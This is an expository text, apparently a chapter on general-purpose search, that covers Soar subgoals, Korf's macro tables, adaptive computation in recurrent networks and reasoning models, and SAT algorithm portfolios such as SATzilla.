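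### Subgoals that arise when a solver gets stuck

SIW takes its subgoals from the user's list. Soar, a program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built in the 1980s as a basis for general intelligence, creates a subgoal whenever it can't decide what to do next. In *Soar* (1986), they explain that all of the program's lasting knowledge consists of if-then rules. Some rules propose actions, and others express preferences such as "this action is better than that one". A fixed procedure combines the preferences and selects an action. If it can't select one, Soar has reached an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar works on the subgoal with the same rules and procedure, so another impasse can occur there and lead to another subgoal.

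Laird and colleagues use this position of the 8-puzzle, with the goal on the right:

```
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Soar can move 6 down, 5 left or 7 right. With no rule for preferring one of these moves, it reaches a tie impasse and creates the subgoal of choosing among them. There it tries to evaluate each move, but no rule gives a value directly. This causes a second impasse and a further subgoal, in which Soar simulates the move and scores the result. A move gets 1 point if it puts the tile where it belongs, −1 if it takes the tile away from there, and 0 otherwise. Moving 6 down scores 1 and the other two moves score −1, which breaks the tie and ends both subgoals.

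Soar saves the result as a new rule through a process called chunking. Soar traces which facts the result depended on and keeps only those that existed before the subgoal. The new rule gives 1 point to any move that puts a tile where it belongs. It applies to every tile, not just tile 6, because Soar never used the tile's number.

On one 8-puzzle problem, Soar explored 20 states without chunking and 15 with it, because rules it learned early in the problem helped later on. On a second attempt at the same problem, it explored 10, the length of its solution. When it had instead practiced on a problem with a different start and goal, it explored 16.

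A larger test used a version of R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Without chunking, Soar took 1,583 decisions to work through 15 configuration tasks. With chunking, and with rules carried over from task to task, it took 1,361. Most of this reduction came from repetition within individual tasks. Rules from one task helped little with the others, and some were too general and led the search the wrong way. After a second round of learning on the same tasks, the total was 261, but by then Soar had seen every task several times.

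*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a much larger version of Soar, with separate memories for facts and experiences, that still creates subgoals in the same way. Soar distinguishes three kinds of impasse: no action is proposed, there is no clear choice among several, or Soar doesn't know how to carry out the chosen one. Because the third kind leads to a subgoal, a rule can propose an action as broad as "set the table" and leave the details to that subgoal.

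### Storing solutions as new actions

Korf's answer to Rubik's Cube was to store sequences of actions and treat each one as a single action, a macro-operator. A useful macro may undo earlier subgoals along the way, as long as it restores them by the end and achieves one more. In the 8-puzzle, Korf's first subgoal is to get the empty cell into the middle, and the others put the tiles in place one at a time. Suppose only 6, 7 and 8 are still wrong:

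```
1 2 3        1 2 3
7 _ 4        8 _ 4
6 8 5        7 6 5
```

The macro "up, right, down, left" moves tile 8 up, tile 6 right, tile 7 down and tile 8 left. This puts all three tiles in place and returns the empty cell to the middle.

Korf's program arranges its macros in a table with a column for each subgoal and a row for each place where the tile could be. It looks up where the next tile is, applies the macro from that cell of the table and goes on to the next column, so it doesn't search at all. Seven columns are enough, because the last two tiles fall into place with the others. The columns need 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 macros, which is 35 in total. The number of positions they cover is a product instead of a sum:

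9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440

The full Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, and 238 macros solve it in about 86 moves on average. For the small cube, 75 macros are enough to solve it in 27 moves on average, roughly three times as many as the shortest solution needs.

The program finds all the macros in one search from the goal, which takes about as long as solving a single instance without them. It can then reach other goals by going from the start to the goal the table was built for, and then following the solution from the new goal to that goal in reverse. This roughly doubles the number of moves.

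The method needs a description of the problem in which an action's effect on one tile doesn't depend on tiles that come later in the order. This is true if the description lists the position of each tile, but generally not if it lists the tile in each position. Laird and colleagues rebuilt the 8-puzzle table in Soar and found that the description also affects how much the solver can reuse. With a plain grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules for the 35 macros. With a description of how the tiles lie relative to each other and to their goals, it needed 61, and those rules also worked for rotated and mirrored positions and for other goals.

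Stored macros can also slow a search down. In the earlier example with ten actions and a 12-step plan, suppose the solver adds two macros of six steps each. If the plan consists of these two macros, the solver tries at most 12² = 144 sequences. If neither macro helps, it has 12 options at each of 12 steps, or about 8.9 × 10¹² sequences, nine times as many as before. Korf's program avoids this slowdown because it doesn't search once the table is complete.

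Program-library learning applies the same idea to computer programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) takes tasks given as examples, such as pairs of texts before and after an edit, and searches for short programs that fit them. It then finds parts that several programs share and adds a part to its library if that reduces the combined length of the library and programs. It also trains a neural network to predict which library parts a task will need, which addresses the problem of useless macros. The next round of search starts with the larger library and the better predictions.

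The researchers tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program-writing competition. It solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes before training on other text-editing tasks, and 79.6% afterwards. The best program in the competition had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors for each problem, and with the same resources DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The test problems were new to it, so this is stronger evidence of reuse than Soar's repeated tasks. The researchers used the same learning method for every subject, such as text editing, drawing or physical laws, but they gave each subject its own starting set of program parts and trained a separate library for it.

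### Where the subgoals come from

A solver can use recursion and still be specialised. Merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Its programmer chose that split in advance, so every subproblem is sorting a shorter list, and the method can't solve any other kind of problem.

Recursion alone is therefore weak evidence that a solver is general-purpose. A better criterion is whether the solver can produce suitable subgoals for a problem that its designer didn't have in mind. Korf's program fails this test because a person chooses the subgoals and their order. SIW chooses the order but not the subgoals, so it can't split a goal that consists of a single fact.

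Some planners generate subgoals themselves. Suppose the parcel for Portland is in a locked warehouse in San Francisco, and the key is in Las Vegas. The user states only the goal "the parcel is in Portland". A planner can look for landmarks, which are facts that every plan has to make true. One way to find them is to take a relaxed version of the problem, in which actions never make a fact false, then forbid one fact and check whether the goal is still reachable. Without "the key is aboard" the door never opens, and without "the door is open" nobody can load the parcel, so both are landmarks. The planner needs no knowledge of keys or doors beyond the list of actions.

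Lipovetzky and Geffner used landmarks in a planner that, like IW, also looks for new combinations of facts. It solved 1,070 of the 1,150 problems, while LAMA, one of the best planners of the time, solved 1,065. A simplified version that preferred states with fewer landmarks left to reach solved 776. When it also preferred actions that looked helpful and states with new combinations of facts, it solved 965 without any estimate of the distance to the goal.

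A subgoal is a landmark only if every successful plan must achieve it. If the van could also get the parcel from a second, unlocked warehouse, neither the key nor the open door would be a landmark, even if using the key were quicker. A threat in chess is similar, according to *Searching for Search*, because every successful plan has to deal with it.

Soar's subgoals cover more, since any decision can lead to one, including the decision of how to evaluate a move. They also arise on unfamiliar problems, because Soar creates them when its rules leave a decision open. But a subgoal such as "choose between these three moves" concerns Soar's own next step and doesn't identify a useful position halfway to the solution. If no rule helps to evaluate a position, Soar tries one move after another to ever greater depth, much like a blind search. In 1986, Soar also couldn't take on new tasks by itself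 or create new ways to represent them, so a person had to write down the states, the actions and the test for success before any subgoal could arise.

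## Spending more computation on harder instances

When none of Soar's rules favours a move, Soar looks further ahead, so a hard choice takes it longer than an easy one. Spending more computation on harder instances is one of the six proposed criteria for general-purpose search. A solver meets it if its running time rises with the difficulty of the instance and a larger time budget lets it solve more instances.

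A program that repeats the same failed attempt more often on longer inputs takes more time but gains nothing from it. The table for a single maze fails both conditions because it only looks up stored turns. Levin's universal search meets both because it keeps giving every program more steps until one finds a solution.

Applying the criterion requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the solver's own running time, because otherwise the first condition would be true by definition. Instance size, the obvious candidate, can be misleading.

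### Difficulty and size

The standard example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of clauses containing variables that can be true or false. In the version called 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables, such as "A or not B or C". This clause rules out only A false, B true and C false, one of the eight possible combinations. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, or report that there are none.

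Suppose someone draws L random clauses over 75 variables. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so the average number of solutions is

2⁷⁵ × (7/8)^L

Random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and 225 clauses have about 3.4 billion solutions on average, so a solver can set the variables one at a time and will rarely have to go back. With 450 clauses the average is about 0.0003, so almost no formula has a solution, but contradictions appear early and the solver can rule out many assignments at once. The hard formulas are in between. They have few solutions or none, and the solver often detects a wrong choice only after making many more choices.

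*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) made this pattern widely known. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reproduced it for 75 variables with MiniSat, a program dedicated to SAT. MiniSat chooses a variable and a value, fills in every value that this forces and, if it reaches a contradiction, records the cause and goes back. Its median number of choices was highest near 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 320 clauses. Near the same ratio, the share of formulas with a solution fell from almost 1 to almost 0.

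A formula with 450 clauses is therefore larger than one with 320 but usually easier. At a fixed ratio, though, the work still grows with the number of variables. The sudden drop in solvable formulas doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. With two variables per clause instead of three, the drop occurs at a ratio of 1, yet a known algorithm solves every such formula in time proportional to its length.

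### When to stop thinking

A solver usually can't tell in advance how hard an instance is, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Such a rule is most useful for an anytime algorithm, which can return an answer whenever someone interrupts it and tends to return better answers the longer it runs. A* had a complete route to Seattle on its list after two steps and a shorter one after four, so a version that returned the best complete route so far would be an anytime algorithm from the second step on.

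Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from the time it takes. The solver continues as long as this value is positive. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, Liu (1999) writes that a computation isn't worth doing if it takes more time than its benefit justifies or if its result can't affect the decision.

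Suppose the delivery van can take a highway, which takes 100 minutes, or a mountain road, which takes 70 minutes with probability 0.3 and 130 minutes with probability 0.7. The mountain road takes 112 minutes on average, so without further information the van should take the highway. If the driver first finds out how the mountain road is today, the expected driving time is

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91 minutes

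The information saves 9 minutes on average, so it is worth getting if that takes 5 minutes but not if it takes 10. If the mountain road took either 105 or 130 minutes, the information would save no time, because the van would take the highway anyway.

With an anytime algorithm, the solver makes this comparison repeatedly. Suppose a program improves a delivery round while the van waits, and predicts that five successive minutes of planning will shorten the round by 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 minutes. It should stop after four minutes, with the round 22.5 minutes shorter, because a fifth minute of waiting would save only 0.75 minutes. For an easy round, where it predicts savings of 2 minutes and then 0.5, it should stop after one minute.

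The rule gives harder instances more time only while progress is likely. If the solver detects that an instance is hopeless, it should stop at once, so its running time should rise with difficulty up to some point and then fall. A short run on a very hard instance can still meet the criterion.

The rule can also stop too early if the solver applies it one step at a time. If the driver needs two phone calls of 2 minutes each to learn about the mountain road, and neither call settles anything alone, the first call looks like a waste. Together, the calls take 4 minutes and save 9. Estimating the gain takes time too, so the solver can't compare all possible sequences of computations before it starts.

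### Networks that run for longer on larger problems

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of calculation on easy and hard inputs of the same size. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks instead, which apply the same block of layers again and again. The number of repetitions can change after training:

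f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here p turns the problem x into an internal representation, r is the block repeated for m iterations, and h reads off the answer.

The researchers used three tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the network gets a string of bits and must output, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd, so 100101 becomes 111001. In the maze task, it must mark the shortest path, and in the chess task, it must find the best move in a puzzle. Because the size of a chessboard is fixed, the researchers measured difficulty with ratings that the website Lichess computes from its users' successes and failures. In all three tasks, networks trained on easy problems did better on hard ones when they ran for more iterations than in training.

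Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings got only 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right with 9 to 11 iterations. With more iterations, they got over 90% of longer strings right. Ordinary networks, even deeper ones, did much worse.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that such networks often improved and then got worse if they ran for too long, which they call overthinking. To prevent this, they gave the network the original problem again at every iteration, so that it can't lose it. In training, they also often made the network continue from a partial solution produced by a random number of iterations, so that it can't learn steps that work only at a particular iteration.

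| Networks | Trained on | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 9 × 9 mazes | 13 × 13 mazes | about 50% with 20 iterations, over 70% with 25 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 97% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 9 × 9 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 97% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 9 × 9 mazes | 201 × 201 mazes | 74% |

The networks in the last three rows trained with at most 30 iterations but needed about 200 for the long strings and 2,000 for a 201 × 201 maze. Without the changes, the networks solved none of the 512-bit strings.

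These networks need more iterations when more work is left. When Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after a network had finished, the network corrected its answer. Corrections took longer for bits nearer the start of the string, which affect more of the output. The networks don't determine when to stop, but they keep an answer once they settle on it, so the researchers could simply run them for a long time.

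Some earlier networks learned when to stop, using an extra unit that estimates whether to continue and a training penalty for each additional step. A preliminary experiment in the 2022 work suggests that pressure to finish quickly can hurt performance. Networks whose training counted errors more heavily at later iterations solved only 72% of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59 × 59 mazes, though they solved 94% of the 33 × 33 mazes.

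*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) reports that one of the maze networks had roughly learned dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends one after another until only the path is left. This method works in mazes of any size but not in mazes with loops, and the network failed on those. It also failed when the start wasn't at a dead end, which dead-end filling can handle. Extra iterations therefore helped with larger mazes of the same kind, but not with other kinds.

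These networks remain hard to train. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) limits how strongly the repeated block can amplify a change in its input. Its networks were trained on 17 × 17 mazes because training on 9 × 9 mazes often produced trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. They were tested on 33 × 33 mazes. *DART* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to invalid solutions far outnumbering valid ones. It changes the training but not the network, and it doesn't include a learned rule for stopping either.

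### The Apple puzzle study

Some language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes another pass through the network, so the length of the reasoning roughly measures the extra computation.

In June 2025, a group at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

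- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces in a row have to swap sides, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
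- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, as in the Sussman anomaly.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that answer directly. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18% of attempts and failed from nine disks on.

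The reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but only until accuracy collapsed. It then got shorter, even though the models were mostly far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Russell and Wefald's rule would also produce shorter reasoning on hopeless instances, and the length of the reasoning can't show which explanation is right. More troubling, the models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle, so they apparently had trouble carrying out the steps even without any search.

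### Replies to the study

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. It was largely written by the language model Claude Opus and made three main objections.

One objection concerned output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, the 8,191 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

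Another objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible instances. The third was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, whereas in Blocks World each move must be chosen from many.

The objection about impossible instances was correct, and the Apple group removed them in a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. The models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves, and the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit but thinks the models ended their answers before they had to. Stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves near the beginning. The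 short program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard solution is in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it without solving anything.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

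The River Crossing tests used only solvable instances, and the model solved the puzzle reliably even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those instances are large but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The model used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Much like MiniSat, it spent more computation on harder instances rather than on larger ones.

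### Newer measurements

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a language model can adjust how much it reasons. On tasks such as deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the input, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it answered almost perfectly without reasoning, and it didn't write more as the list grew.

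Extra reasoning also helps models solve harder problems. On the 300 logic puzzles of *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as without reasoning. No model solved more than 81 puzzles (27%), so GPT-5.2 evidently went from one to 81. But at the highest setting, 35% of its requests failed before it returned an answer.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables, which a computer could solve by trying at most 1,024 assignments. The accuracy of models such as GPT-4o fell to about 10% near the critical ratio. DeepSeek-R1 did much better, and its reasoning often looked like a search that tries a value and backtracks after a contradiction.

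Zhang and colleagues used larger formulas and asked 12 models to report how many choices they had made. The counts showed no peak like MiniSat's. But self-reported counts don't measure the models' computation, so they don't show that the models worked equally hard on all formulas.

Their other test is more informative. They took formulas without a solution and changed each one slightly, for instance by negating one variable in one clause, so that it had a solution. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets one formula in each pair right but never both. GPT-5 got both right for 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% of pairs with 50. At 50 variables, only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

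*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes the newest results, from October 2026. In April, three models from the spring, including GPT-5.4, solved none of 200 puzzles of each of several kinds. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 tried 50 of each kind.

| Puzzles | Solved | Average tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles of a type called Snowflake | 100% | 3,797 |
| Very hard Sudokus | 54% | 50,794 |
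| Hard mazes | 26% | 14,319 |

The model wrote 13 times as much on the Sudokus as on the Snowflake puzzles, which were easier for it. But it wrote much less on the mazes than on the Sudokus, although it solved only half as many mazes. It reached its token limit on 14 of the 50 Sudokus, so a higher limit might have helped. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that on more complex puzzles, longer reasoning often stayed invalid or broke down into repetition.

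### Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Spending more computation on harder instances isn't sufficient to make a search process general-purpose. MiniSat meets this criterion because its running time depends on a formula's difficulty as well as its size, and it solves more formulas when given more time. But it accepts only formulas made of clauses. People use it for timetabling, planning and checking computer chips by translating these problems into clauses, so the breadth comes from the translation. The maze network that learned dead-end filling is even narrower, and it also meets the criterion on mazes without loops.

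Whether a solver needs to spend more computation on harder instances depends on the size of the problem class. Korf's table of 35 macros solves every position of the 8-puzzle without search, so a solver with stored answers can treat hard and easy instances alike. For larger classes, storing answers becomes impossible. There are about 10¹¹⁷⁰ different formulas with 75 variables and 320 clauses, and nobody knows a small set of macros that solves them all.

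A fast method can also make extra time unnecessary, as it does for satisfiability problems with two variables per clause. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the tasks a model can do without writing out any reasoning have grown from ones that take people just under a minute, for GPT-4, to ones that take about three minutes, for GPT-5.5, although the true figure for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 62 minutes. It can be hard to tell whether such a model has stored more answers or fits more calculation into each pass.

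When some instances need more time than others, a solver that stops as soon as it finishes each one can solve more instances within a fixed budget than a solver that always runs for the maximum time. Suppose 99 of 100 instances take one second each and the last takes 1,000. The first solver needs 1,099 seconds for all of them, while the second, running for 1,000 seconds on each, needs 100,000. Both solve all 100 instances if they have that much time, but with a budget of 2,000 seconds, the second solver finishes only two.

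## Using one method on unrelated problems

People use MiniSat to draw up timetables and to check computer chips because they can translate both problems into logical clauses. Another program could do both jobs by containing a timetabler, a chip checker and a routine that recognises which kind of problem has come in. The two programs might give the same answers in the same time, but MiniSat searches for both answers with one method, while the combined program shares only the routine that chooses between its two parts.

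Here, a program reuses a method if problems with little else in common depend on the same part of the program. One way to detect this is to remove a part and see which problems the program then solves more slowly or not at all. Removing the step that fills in forced values would slow MiniSat at both timetabling and checking chips. A program that combines a separate timetabler and chip checker would still check chips without its timetabler.

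### A program that picks a specialist

An algorithm portfolio is a set of solvers with a procedure for choosing among them. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) built *SATzilla*, a portfolio for satisfiability (SAT) problems, because no SAT solver is best on all of them. Of the formulas that at least one of seven solvers could solve, the solver Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the random ones and 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% and 84%.

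To prepare SATzilla, the researchers ran every solver on thousands of formulas and recorded the running times. They also computed 48 features of each formula, such as the number of clauses per variable and the progress of a one-second trial search. For each solver, they then fitted a weighted sum of the features that predicts the logarithm of its running time. The logarithm matters because times range from milliseconds to weeks. When a new formula arrives, SATzilla

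1. runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy
2. computes the features, or switches to a fixed backup solver if this takes more than a minute
3. predicts how long each solver would need
4. runs the solver with the shortest predicted time, and the next best one if that crashes

Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, in a field of more than 30 solvers. Xu and his co-authors then gave the program 19 solvers to choose from and had it predict a competition score instead of a running time. They trained one version for each category of formula and a general version for all categories. The general version first estimates a formula's category and whether it has a solution.

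| Test formulas | Best single solver | SATzilla for that category | General SATzilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.4% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Handmade | 72.4% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Industrial | 85.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| All three mixed | 62.9% | – | 92.9% |

The general version lost a little performance by covering a wider range of formulas. The loss was larger on handmade formulas, where it often misjudged whether a solution existed. On the mixed set, it picked a 2007 version of MiniSat more often than any other solver, but for only about a fifth of the formulas left after the quick runs.

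The percentages leave out about 28% of the 5,680 formulas in the collection, because none of the 19 solvers could solve them within 20 minutes. Within a given time limit, a portfolio can at best solve the formulas that at least one of its members can solve. Members of very different kinds can also share a weakness. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a search for formulas that are hard for four solvers with different approaches at once. The hardest one took even the fastest of the four 1.36 seconds, which is over 130 times as long as a typical formula but still a short time.

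The method for building a portfolio works in other fields, but people have to redo the field-specific parts each time. Xu and colleagues note that choosing the features generally takes a domain expert. In databases, the order in which tables are combined can make a query fast or very slow. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) trains a separate model for each workload and falls back on the database's default rule. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) compares a learned selector with the best single solver and with an ideal selector that always picks the right solver. With 60 seconds per instance, the learned selector closed about 76% of the gap between the best single solver and the ideal selector, but only on the few instances where the choice of solver made a difference.

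Competition organisers have had to decide whether a portfolio counts as a solver. SAT Challenge 2012 gave separate awards in its Application track to the best single-engine solver, glucose, and the best portfolio, a version of SATzilla. The 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle richer formulas than SAT solvers do, define a portfolio as a combination of two or more solvers on the same input and generally allow it only in the parallel track. Entrants who aren't sure whether the definition covers their program can ask the organisers.

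### Counting the cost of each new problem

Instead of judging the design, one can count how much somebody has to write, or a program has to learn, for each added problem. Suppose a specialised solver takes s lines of code, a shared solver takes m lines, and each problem needs a description of d lines before the shared solver can work on it. For N problems, the totals are

- N separate solvers: N × s
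- one shared solver: m + N × d

The shared solver is shorter in total if N > m / (s − d). With s = 2,000, m = 10,000 and d = 100, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,900, or about 5.3, so the shared solver is shorter for six or more problems.

| Problems | Separate solvers | One shared solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 lines | 10,100 lines |
| 5 | 10,000 lines | 10,500 lines |
| 6 | 12,000 lines | 10,600 lines |
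| 100 | 200,000 lines | 20,000 lines |

The amount of code needed to add a problem is more informative than the total. Each new problem takes 2,000 lines with separate solvers and 100 with the shared one, even when there are only one or two problems and the shared solver seems wasteful. A portfolio takes slightly more code per problem than separate solvers do, because its selector must also learn to recognise the new problem.

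The count of problem-specific code, d, is easy to manipulate, so it has to include everything written for the new problem. A* is short, but a person has to supply its heuristic, and if that takes 1,900 lines, the shared solver saves no work. Without this rule, a program that simply runs any code it receives would look like the ideal shared solver, even though someone would still have to write the code to solve each problem.

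A method's short description is weak evidence that it is general unless we also limit the time and memory it can use. A program that tries every string of letters needs only a test for success, but it solves almost nothing within a day. Comparing two designs by the length of their descriptions makes sense only if both solve the same problems within the same time and memory.

How closely the problems are related also matters. A general route finder needs only a new map to handle another country, but a program specialized for the first country's roads would need little more, since most of its code would carry over. One test of whether two problems are unrelated is how much having a solver for one shortens the work of writing a solver for the other. If the second solver would still take nearly 2,000 lines, a general method that needs only a 100-line description of the second problem is impressive.

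For programs that learn, the work of adapting to a new problem can be in training rather than in code. Adding one solver to SATzilla requires running it on the 3,976 training and validation formulas for up to 20 minutes each. This can take 55 days on one processor, not counting any work on the solver itself. The Craftax agent needed changes to only a small share of its weights for a new goal, but finding those changes took a twentieth as much training as the agent's original training. A claim about how much work a new problem takes should therefore specify whether it counts code, weights or training.

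### One method that depends on what the solver knows

Weak methods, such as generate-and-test and hill climbing, apply to many problems because they need little knowledge of any one of them. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed organising knowledge so that whatever the solver knows about the task produces the appropriate search behaviour, without any component choosing a method. A portfolio program, by contrast, could contain 30 weak methods and a selector that chooses among them.

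Soar can use one method on unrelated problems because its fixed decision procedure acts on whatever preferences its rules supply. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) call a small set of added rules a method increment because it changes the method Soar appears to use.

A lock has three dials of ten digits each, set to 000. An action turns one dial by one digit, and 9 is next to 0. The lock opens at 472. A solver given only the actions and the test for success has no reason to prefer one turn over another. It can use generate-and-test, trying the 1,000 combinations without repeating any until the lock opens, which takes about 500 tests on average.

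Now suppose the lock has a gauge that shows how many turns are left. Two more pieces of knowledge change the behaviour:

- the value of a combination is the reading on the gauge
- a combination with a lower reading is better

With both rules, the solver tries the six possible turns, compares the readings and keeps the best. The combination 472 is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 turns away, so the solver needs at most 9 × 6 = 54 readings. This is hill climbing, though nobody has written a hill-climbing program. Without the second rule, the readings have no effect and the solver just does generate-and-test. If it also has a rule for returning to earlier combinations when they look better, it does a form of best-first search. If it has a rule that gives the right turn at every step, it makes nine turns without searching.

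Giving a search more knowledge about a problem doesn't always help. In the 8-puzzle position with 1 and 2 swapped and 5 and 6 swapped, every first move raises the Manhattan distance, so a hill climber that only accepts improvements stops there. A blind search would eventually solve the puzzle.

By 1991, versions of Soar had used more than 30 search methods, including mixtures such as hill climbing with depth-first search. Laird and colleagues and Rosenbloom and his co-authors list tasks of many kinds:

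- puzzles and games, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the eight-queens problem and tic-tac-toe
- short routine tasks, such as syllogisms and finding a root of a quadratic equation
- expert tasks, such as configuring computers, diagnosing illnesses, designing algorithms and scheduling work in a factory
- small demonstrations of parsing sentences, learning concepts and proving theorems
- moving toy blocks with a camera and a robot arm

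The list is broad, but the tasks differ greatly in how much knowledge they need. The puzzles need little. For the expert tasks, the developers gave Soar the knowledge from an existing expert system. The original program for configuring computers had 3,300 rules, and the Soar version covered only about a quarter of what it did. Soar makes decisions, sets subgoals and learns in the same way on all these tasks, but the knowledge is mostly new each time, so d is large.

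Learning can reduce the need for outside advice within a task. In an experiment with subtraction on paper, Soar had the individual steps, such as borrowing from the next column, but its test for success checked only that every column had an answer. A wrong answer could pass, so Soar also needed advice about which steps to try first. From this advice it formed rules such as "if the bottom digit is greater than the top digit, borrow". One or two such rules per step were enough for all subtraction problems with a positive answer. Soar needed outside advice only for the first few problems.

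### Generality against power

The lock also illustrates a trade-off that Allen Newell described in the 1960s. A method that needs little information about a problem applies to many problems, but it can't use any other information that is available. Generate-and-test works on any lock with a test for success but takes about 500 tries. Hill climbing takes at most 54 readings but needs a gauge. The stored combination requires no search but opens only one lock.

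At that time, George Ernst and Newell were extending the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell had developed earlier with Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. GPS compares the current state with the goal, looks for a difference and chooses an action that reduces it. Ernst and Newell tried to widen the range of problems GPS could handle while keeping its power roughly constant. This was a sensible experimental design, because gaining range by losing power would only have exchanged one for the other. GPS worked on eleven kinds of task, including integration, parsing sentences and the Tower of Hanoi, but only on modest examples. For each kind, a person still had to describe the objects and actions and specify which differences were harder to remove.

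*Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) describes how the field shifted from power to generality and back. Each of the earliest programs was built for one hard task, such as chess or theorem proving. From the mid-1960s, researchers turned to small puzzles that needed common sense, such as how a monkey can reach some bananas, to understand everyday reasoning rather than show power. By 1975, the emphasis had moved to expert systems, which were powerful mostly because they contained a great deal of knowledge about one subject.

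Some researchers concluded from expert systems that intelligence depends on knowledge and hardly at all on search. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, became the best-known advocates of this view in the 1980s. They argued that a program performs well on a complex task mainly because it knows a lot about that task, and that no general method can make up for missing knowledge. Consistent with this view, Lenat's program AM got stuck in number theory and geometry because it lacked heuristics about them. A solver could still be general on this view, but it would reuse knowledge across problems rather than a search method. Cyc, a project that Lenat began in 1984, tried to write down common-sense knowledge once so that many programs could use it.

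Newell, writing before Lenat and Feigenbaum's main statement of their view, accepted that programs need much more knowledge than the early ones had. But he observed that knowledge-based programs also used heuristic search, except when the problems were very easy compared with the knowledge that people had put in. He also pointed to the chess programs of the mid-1970s, which succeeded by examining a million positions per move.

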